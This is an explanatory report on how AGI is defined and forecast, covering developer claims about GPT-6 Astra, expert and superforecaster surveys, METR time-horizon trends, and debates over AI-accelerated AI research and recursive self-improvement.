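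Even a perfect driverless car would be little evidence that one AI system can do many kinds of tasks, because software trained only to drive is narrow AI. Claude's help with number theory doesn't mean it can drive, and a driverless taxi can't prove theorems, so crediting "AI" with both abilities combines the skills of different systems.

Another user replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. This is a fair point, since a learner arrives at the first driving lesson able to judge distances and guess what a pedestrian will do. LeCun himself estimates, in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, that all public text on the internet contains about as much information as a child sees in four years.

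But a 17-year-old has been awake for only about 100,000 hours. If LeCun is right that developers have billions of hours of driving data, a teenager's total experience of every kind is less than a ten-thousandth of that. Evolution may have supplied some of the difference. Even so, people seem to learn to drive far more efficiently than machines do, and Chollet wanted to measure this efficiency.

A third user compared LeCun's post to the mockery of ChatGPT in 2024 for failing to count the Rs in "strawberry". Weaknesses like that can disappear quickly, but the one LeCun posted about has lasted longer. In the 2024 Hindustan Times article *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*, LeCun was already arguing that an AI system smarter than people could learn to drive in under a day.

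None of the replies NDTV quotes addresses his point about robots. Household work would be a good test because every kitchen is different. A useful measure would be how many ordinary chores a robot completes in homes it has never seen, with nobody operating it remotely. A polished demonstration in a developer's laboratory would not show how well it works in unfamiliar homes.

LeCun's explanation is that language models lack a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of actions. He has founded a company to build systems that have one, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. His claim that language models can't predict consequences at all is hard to defend, since GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to check its own predictions in ARC-AGI-3. But that game has fixed rules and a small grid, and LeCun expects these models to fail on continuous, noisy data, such as the view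 from a moving car. He also lists mathematics among the subjects where language helps with reasoning, so a language model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not contradict him.

How much his objection counts against AGI depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues define AGI by non-physical tasks, which excludes steering a car and loading a dishwasher. But their definition includes learning new tasks, so the comparison with a learner driver still applies.

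## What AI developers expect, and the claims that AGI has arrived

At the start of 2026, two founders of DeepMind gave different timelines for AGI, largely because they defined the term differently. Shane Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, while Demis Hassabis said it was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036.

### Forecasts with different targets

Legg's date refers to what he calls minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He uses full AGI to mean one that covers the whole range of human thought, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. In December 2025 he said full AGI would come three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

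Hassabis has something closer to full AGI in mind. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) quotes his remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. Hassabis defined AGI as a system with every human cognitive ability, "and I mean all". For him, proving a conjecture would not be enough, because people also come up with the important conjectures. He wanted a system that could propose a theory like general relativity or invent a new genre of art, and that also had the bodily control of an elite athlete.

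If minimal AGI came in 2028, Legg's full AGI would come between 2031 and 2034, which is within Hassabis's range. The two forecasts were nearly the same, apart from the physical skills.

Hassabis has since brought his date forward. In spring 2026 he said at Stanford that AGI might come in 2030, "plus or minus a year". By October he was saying AGI was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In less than a year, the middle of his range moved from about mid-2033 to early 2029.

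It is hard to know how much of this is a change of mind. Tom's Guide attributes part of it to progress with agents, and reports that Hassabis acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. If he still holds to the Davos definition, he and Legg disagree, because he now expects the full range of human ability at about the time Legg expects the minimal version. They may not disagree if he has relaxed the definition.

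The table sets these forecasts beside those of other developers.

| Who | When | Forecast | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | minimal AGI |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | every human ability, including physical ones |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | "human-level" AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | a few years, possibly by 2027 | AGI |
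| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | by the end of 2026 | AGI |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | 12 to 18 months | human-level performance on most professional tasks |

The last three rows rely on TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), a secondhand summary that doesn't define what Amodei or Musk is forecasting. It also says that Hassabis gave AGI roughly a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the five to ten years he gave at Davos. Suleyman's forecast, which sounds among the boldest, sets a lower standard than Hassabis's because most professional tasks don't require a new theory of physics.

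OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target rather than a forecast, and a company may set a target it will probably miss. Outsiders could check it more easily than a date for AGI, but it concerns only one occupation.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a very poorly defined" idea and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age. At Davos, the interviewer told Hassabis that Altman wished everyone could agree that AI had already "whooshed by AGI" and was on its way to superintelligence. Hassabis answered that AGI had always had a scientific definition and that nobody should turn it into a marketing term for commercial gain.

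### The claims about Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made his clearest claim that AGI is here during a press call for the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026: "For me personally, I do think we're there," as Android Authority reports. He did not declare AGI on the company's behalf, and told reporters he would leave it "up to the reader" to decide whether Astra qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials either, Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports.

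His other remarks were vaguer. At the same briefing he said that people might look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", adding, "I think it might be about this model". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting when people will start to use the term, which could happen even if they don't agree on what it means.

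Brockman gave reporters one concrete reason, Astra's skill at operating a computer. He said it can fill out forms and work through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the test of long computer workflows, at about 40 minutes a task by OpenAI's figures, compared with 65.7% at 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is much faster, but its score is only modestly higher and still more than a quarter short of the maximum.

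OpenAI also showed a video in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while handling other jobs, such as searching for food and booking a tennis court, according to Axios. Astra appeared to do these tasks at once, but OpenAI chose the example, and the demonstration doesn't show whether one run of the model was switching between jobs or several runs were working side by side.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further than Brockman. A few days after the launch, he wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". He offered no definition or further evidence, according to *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), a report in the Mexican business magazine Expansión. He had already said in March, before Astra's launch, that AGI had been achieved, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* notes.

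Some people in the industry disagreed. Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI and that he was still "comfortable" with his estimate of a 50% chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay published with the launch that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour", Tom's Hardware reports.

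OpenAI and DeepMind disagree partly about what counts as learning. In April, Hassabis named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as the main things still missing. Brockman told Stratechery that as long as a system learns from its users and adapts to them, whether it stores what it learns in its weights or in a scratchpad is a detail. He thinks written notes have already taken systems "unreasonably far".

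### Checking Astra against proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs the field's conference and journal, reviewed both claims a week after the launch. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so it compared Astra's published results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950.

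Many of these tests have little in common with today's benchmarks. In the coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. The robot student test requires it to enrol at a university and earn a degree, and Nils Nilsson's employment test requires it to do the jobs people do for pay. To pass the Lovelace test, a system must create something its designers can't explain from the way they built it.

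AGI Society found direct evidence about Astra on several of the proposed dimensions, including computer use, software engineering, science and unfamiliar games. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the others, it found. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, it cited evidence from earlier GPT models. A newer model can probably do most of what its predecessors could, but this is still an assumption about Astra.

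The review also distinguishes between the abilities of different systems. OpenAI credited its proposed Navier–Stokes proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, and used Astra to formalise and check it. The proof may be good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it isn't evidence that Astra could find such a proof.

For one of the tests, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose ten substantially different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence that an AI system's intelligence is general. A single spectacular result, such as a proof or a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, would not be enough.

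The pass mark is lenient in one way, because a system that failed completely at two of the tasks could still reach it. Legg's proposed test, by contrast, would first require a system to pass on all the cognitive tasks people typically do. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system would then look for weak points for months, and it would qualify only if they found none. Marcus also says he shares Hassabis's definition, which requires every human ability, so he could accept a score of eight as strong evidence of generality and still deny that the system was AGI.

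Marcus referred to the ten tasks when he replied to Huang. He argued that announcing AGI without defining it confuses the debate, and that Astra also does not meet the usual definitions. According to Expansión, he accepted that Astra had made important progress in areas such as programming, but saw no evidence that its abilities were general.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Like Legg's test, this depends on people searching for a weakness. A single failure would prove Walsh right, even if the model outperformed adults at nearly everything else. He doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general.

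Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definitions of AGI. The company's charter refers to "economically valuable work", and she objects that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. The company's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", is unclear about which humans, at what, and with which tools. She told Information Age that she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. But by that argument nobody could show that Astra isn't AGI either, so it is a better reason to withhold judgement than to reject the claim.

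The charter's definition is flawed but can be partly applied. It requires a system to be broadly capable and to work without someone directing every step, and Business Standard argues that Astra comes closer to the second requirement than any earlier OpenAI model. Yet Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whole multi-step workflows, and fully passed only about a third of the tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*. Neither test had people do the same work under the same conditions, so the scores don't prove that Astra is worse than a professional, but they also don't support the idea that it outperforms people at most valuable work.

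Other critics have questioned the benchmark scores themselves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warn that Astra's record results depend on heavy prompt optimisation. This criticism doesn't quite fit ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's higher score came from a different harness.

### The argument that AGI came years ago

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has a more developed case than either Brockman or Huang, and it doesn't depend on Astra. His 2023 essay with Peter Norvig of Stanford University relied on the fact that language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. In his interview with Musser, the argument runs roughly like this:

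1. Developers train a language model on one task, predicting the next word, just as they train a chess engine on one game.
2. Predicting the next word well takes more than grammar. A model that has to continue a physics lesson, a recipe or a quarrel needs some knowledge of physics, cooking and people.
3. Users can ask for almost anything in words, so a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.
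4. A system whose range of tasks is open-ended is general, even if it does many of them badly.

Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it brings the other abilities too. Evidence from people with brain damage seems to contradict him. They can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language is a separate faculty in humans. He replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. They can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

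The argument is good evidence against calling language models narrow, since a language model can attempt a tax return and a chess engine can't. People disagree about the fourth step because it defines AGI by breadth alone. Someone who thinks AGI must also do the tasks as well as a person will accept the first three steps and reject the conclusion. The argument also doesn't support Huang or Brockman, since it implies that AGI arrived with the first large language models and that Astra is one more improvement.

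Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects instead on grounds of efficiency, as Chollet did. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be smaller than a person's brain and would have read far less than a person, yet would learn and reason better. Better performance would not answer this objection.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. He means this as a criticism, and says that the system lacks a creative spark. But Goertzel is an experienced AI researcher, and a system that could do everything he can, at greater speed, would be well above human level by most of the definitions in use. His remark doesn't show that Astra is such a system, because it covers only the tasks he gave it. It does suggest that people now expect much more of AI, since he criticises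 a system for doing only what an expert can do.

### Money and contracts

Until April 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

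The charter's definition is too inexact for a contract. The 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to earn the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total, according to documents that The Information reported on a year later. Because this test measured profit rather than ability, advertising software could in principle have qualified if it made enough money, while a system that did excellent scientific research for free would not have.

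In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies confirmed in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the verification process still applied.

Microsoft and OpenAI replaced these terms two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, and Brockman told reporters in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual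 concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

So Brockman had no contract to escape when he said "we're there", which removes the most obvious reason to distrust him. But nobody now has a duty to check a developer's claim to have reached AGI. Under the old terms, a formal declaration would have gone to a panel, and Microsoft would have had every reason to look for flaws in it.

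Companies still have ordinary commercial motives for claiming that AGI has arrived. Musser writes that the pursuit of AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment, and Siegler argues that once AGI had become a marketing term, OpenAI lost nothing by using it to its own advantage. Astra came out in the same week as announcements from Anthropic, Meta and Google, so OpenAI was competing for attention. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, which Huang's company sells, and customers who believe that this much computing power produces AGI will want more of it.

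Those who rejected the claim also have interests at stake. Legg works for one of OpenAI's main rivals, whose position would suffer if people accepted that OpenAI had reached AGI first. Marcus publishes his criticism in a newsletter that asks readers to subscribe. These interests are much smaller than Nvidia's, but a reader who trusts Huang less because of his motives has some reason to trust Legg and Marcus less too.

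Developers also know things outsiders don't. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training by about August 2022, although the public didn't get it until the following March. For about seven months, people outside OpenAI were arguing about the limits of language models based on an older generation. In September 2026, OpenAI's staff had a similar advantage because they had access to the internal model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

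This advantage is greatest for forecasts a year or two ahead, because the developer may already have seen part of what it is predicting. It matters much less for claims about released models. Outside testers can use Astra, so Brockman's private knowledge gives his opinion of it little extra weight. Private knowledge can also bias insiders. Brockman admits that once OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only flaws in the old one.

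### How earlier predictions have turned out

Legg's forecast is the oldest. He first published it in 2011, a year before the image-recognition network AlexNet drew wide attention to deep learning. In October 2023 he still gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, but said he wouldn't be surprised if it hadn't, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. Three years later he hadn't changed the figure.

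Legg has kept to his forecast for fifteen years, which shows consistency but not accuracy. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Legg's 50% forecast will score 0.25 whether or not AGI comes in time. A 90% forecast would have scored 0.01 if it did and 0.81 if it didn't.

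Legg may also have changed what he is predicting. IT之家 describes his 2023 target as human-level AI, and by 2025 he was calling it minimal AGI. These could be two names for the same thing. But if minimal AGI is easier to achieve, he has kept the same date only because he changed the target. His forecast looks better than it once did because Hassabis has moved his own estimate earlier, to nearly the same year, but the two are colleagues and could easily both be wrong.

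Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then changed the date to 2026, TechBullion reports. The first prediction was clearly wrong. The second deadline hasn't quite passed, but he would presumably count that forecast as correct, since he declared in November that superintelligence had arrived. Few others would, which is a reason to choose in advance who will judge whether AGI has arrived. The panel in the Microsoft contract was meant to have that role.

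Brockman has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he expected AGI to come in one big moment and now says it came in bits and pieces. He also underestimated ChatGPT. OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to test it before the launch, and he thought the public would not get excited until GPT-4. More recently, he says, people in the field thought models would need extremely long context windows, but notes in a scratchpad worked much better than expected. His rule of thumb is that AI always takes a little longer than people expect to reach a given ability and is then more powerful than they imagined.

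The deadlines for the forecasts by Amodei, Suleyman and Hassabis haven't passed. Suleyman's will be the first that outsiders can check properly, because its deadline falls between February and August 2027 and it concerns professional tasks, which researchers already know how to test. Amodei's will be harder to judge, because "within a few years, possibly by 2027" could still be correct if nothing happened until 2029.

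Sceptics have made mistakes too. Most of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators wrongly expected the research agents to get stuck on the engineering. Hassabis's doubts at Davos have so far held up better. He said the systems of the time were "nowhere near" AGI, however many of the Erdős problems, a famous set of mathematical puzzles, they solved, because solving a problem is easier than finding one worth solving. Even the Riemann proof, if correct, would not show that an AI system can find such a problem, because one person posed it and another chose to work on it.

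It is too early to judge the longer-range sceptical forecasts. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, puts AGI about a decade away. Marcus wrote in 2026 that there would be no AGI this decade and that the field was "not even close". He and Legg could both be right if, by 2028, a system could do the thinking most people do in a normal week but still had no chance of coming up with general relativity.

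## Surveys of researchers and forecasts from trends

In most surveys, researchers and forecasters expect AGI later than the developers do. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and other specialists. In its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, said 2047 under the same assumption, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

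### What the surveys asked

The institute counted a system as AGI only if it was commercially available and outperformed the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost at most five times as much as the human labour. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but only matched the average museum curator would not qualify.

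The panel also had to forecast when a majority of its members would agree that such a system exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the others will argue about it for five years should answer 2040.

AI Impacts, a project that surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, asks about "high-level machine intelligence". The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and concerns what is feasible, not what people will adopt. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put nearly the same questions to 2,778 researchers in October 2023. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026.

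Metaculus, a forecasting website open to the public, has two relevant questions. One concerns "weakly general" AI, a single system that passes a set of tests including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The other concerns the "first general AI system", which must pass harder tests and assemble a complicated model car.

| Source | Date of answers | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
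| AI Impacts | 2022 | machines better and cheaper at every task | about 2060 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | same | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | same | 2047, if before 2100 |
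| Metaculus | July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "first general AI system" | October 2032 |

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about methods instead of dates. In its panel's March 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The result is hard to apply to late 2026 because "current approaches" now means something different. Reasoning models were new then, and developers have since trained them much further and connected them to tools and memory. A respondent who doubted that larger chatbots would be enough might still doubt it but expect the newer methods to succeed.

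### How the condition and the wording change the date

The institute asked experts to date AGI on the assumption that it arrives before 2100, which makes it sound closer than they think it is. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this assumption holds. If it does, the median estimate is a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, so the overall chance by then is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. An overall chance of 50% would need a conditional chance of 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance rises from 50% for 2050 to 75% for 2065, so it would reach 62.5% around 2057. These figures are approximate, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

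The experts also gave AGI a 25% conditional chance of arriving by 2039, or about 20% overall. So a median of 2050 is compatible with a substantial chance of AGI within thirteen years.

Small differences in wording can move the date much further than that. In October 2023, AI Impacts' respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. The 69-year gap suggests that researchers don't have a settled date in mind, and that they answer differently when they picture a task than when they picture a whole occupation.

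The age of the answers matters too. AI Impacts' median moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five by December 2024. The last group of researchers had not seen any of the 2026 models, and their answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The institute's answers are much more recent but give a later date. Its higher standard of human performance doesn't explain this, since AI Impacts' standard is at least as high. The panels contain different people, and the institute's panel also had to predict its own members' agreement.

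### What the forecasters got wrong

A survey's accuracy on near-term questions gives some indication of how much to trust its long-term answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark progress had outpaced most forecasters' expectations, which suggests that the median expert was substantially underestimating it.

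In its spring survey, the institute asked experts how long the best model's 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. METR's record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, so most of the predicted increase had already happened with more than seven months left in the year.

The same experts gave an even chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, as METR originally estimated for the years since 2019, a model would reach eight hours in early 2027. The median expert therefore expected progress to become much slower than at any time in METR's data. Superforecasters said 2028, which still implies a slowdown.

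The experts have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, which makes their 2050 forecast for AGI more likely to be too late. But they could be too pessimistic about software tasks and still be about right on whole occupations, since models fail most of the freelance projects and professional assignments that researchers give them.

### Extending the trend in time horizons

The usual alternative to asking experts is to extend a trend. METR's time horizon suits this because it has risen roughly exponentially. If a model can now complete tasks of length h, and the horizon doubles every T months, the time until it reaches length H is

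t = T × log₂(H/h)

In May 2026, METR put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at 16 hours or more. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long as 16 hours. The horizon would therefore have to double about 3.4 times from 16 hours to reach one month.

Estimates of the doubling time vary. METR's January 2026 data gave 89 days for models since 2024 and about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Most later estimates are close to four months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their estimates from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, depending on the author. The table applies the three rates to METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Mythos Preview, counting from May 2026.

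| Doubling time | One-month tasks at 50% success | One-month tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (March 2027) | 17 months (October 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (June 2027) | 23 months (April 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |

These dates assume a constant rate of growth, but the past rate has not been constant. Using the rate from one past period instead of another moves the 50% date by more than a year. An error in the starting point matters less. If Mythos Preview's real horizon was 32 hours, a model would reach a one-month horizon only one doubling time earlier.

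The calculation also assumes that a 50% success rate is the one that matters. An employer may gain little from an agent that succeeds half the time, if someone has to check every result and redo the failures. Requiring 80% success delays the forecast date for one-month tasks by seven months at the fastest rate and by 16 at the slowest, and even 80% would be poor for a professional. The 50% and 80% horizons also don't always rise together. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that when METR first tested the model, its 50% horizon was a record 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

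The most doubtful assumption is that METR's software tasks represent work in general. A month of debugging and a month as a school principal take the same number of hours, but the principal's month consists largely of talking to people, deciding what matters, and dealing with the results of earlier decisions. The estimates in the table are therefore for when agents will do month-long projects of the kind METR tests, not for when they will do most jobs.

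Another difficulty is that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to automate a job, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In April, Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement for automating all coding from an 80% horizon of three years to one of one year. At a four-month doubling time, that alone brings the forecast date forward by more than six months, although the change reflects a judgement about how impressive one model was.

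### Is progress getting faster?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Growth has been steady since then. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, close to the rate of the year before. No point on the scale marks human level, so extending the trend can predict a future score but not a date for AGI.

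METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic after examining the company's internal data and holding about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

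The estimate depends on which models METR includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated 1.4 times when it counted models from all developers, and that other analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later growth look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A company catching up with its rivals can also improve faster than the frontier.

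Unreleased models explain part of the difference from the public record. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that public models alone can suggest a constant rate apart from a single jump at Mythos. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's newer figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that METR thought Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration.

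METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

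METR was not paid for the work and, as an outside body, had less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate. It also notes that the estimate could be wrong. The index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks with answers that are easy to verify, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison.

### The AI Futures forecasts

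METR's report had its largest effect on the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (10 November 2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

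Lifland and colleagues first consider how much of the acceleration in METR's data is due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from the old rate to 1.9 times that rate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even under the most aggressive version of the group's model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

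| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels that Anthropic reports for its own tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
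| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The five methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most of them rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's records or the opinions of Anthropic's staff. If one of those inputs is wrong, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. The earliest date also moves later when the model has to match both a smaller AI effect in May and the large one in November.

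METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were only 1.3 times the old one. If 80% of that increase came from AI, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.24 times the old one. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year, so a result at the low end of METR's range would be close to what he expected. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject urgent. They warn that their modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

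The group's forecasts have also changed a lot in one year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the forecast dates moved only slightly earlier. Frequent changes are a reasonable response to new evidence, but they also show how much one new estimate can shift the dates.

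Even some people who expect rapid progress consider the November forecast too confident. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

The case for a fast transition rests mainly on AI speeding up AI research, as each better model helps researchers build the next. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for different things. Two economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that these differing definitions have caused much of the confusion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which they wrote with seven co-authors, distinguishes a feedback loop from a self-sustaining acceleration. A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs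 become inputs to a later version, as has long been true of AI. A self-sustaining acceleration exists only when AI can keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute.

In a simplified example, staff and computing power stay fixed, and the latest doubling of AI capability took four months. Each doubling makes research r times as fast, but the easy ideas run out, so the next doubling needs d times as much research. Each doubling therefore takes d/r times as long as the one before.

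If r is 1.5 and d is 2, the next doublings take 5.3 months, then 7.1, then 9.5, so progress slows even though AI is speeding up the research. If r is 2.5 and d is still 2, they take 3.2 months, then 2.6, then 2.0. The total then never exceeds 16 months, however many doublings there are, so something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop them. Automating all AI research therefore doesn't guarantee an acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

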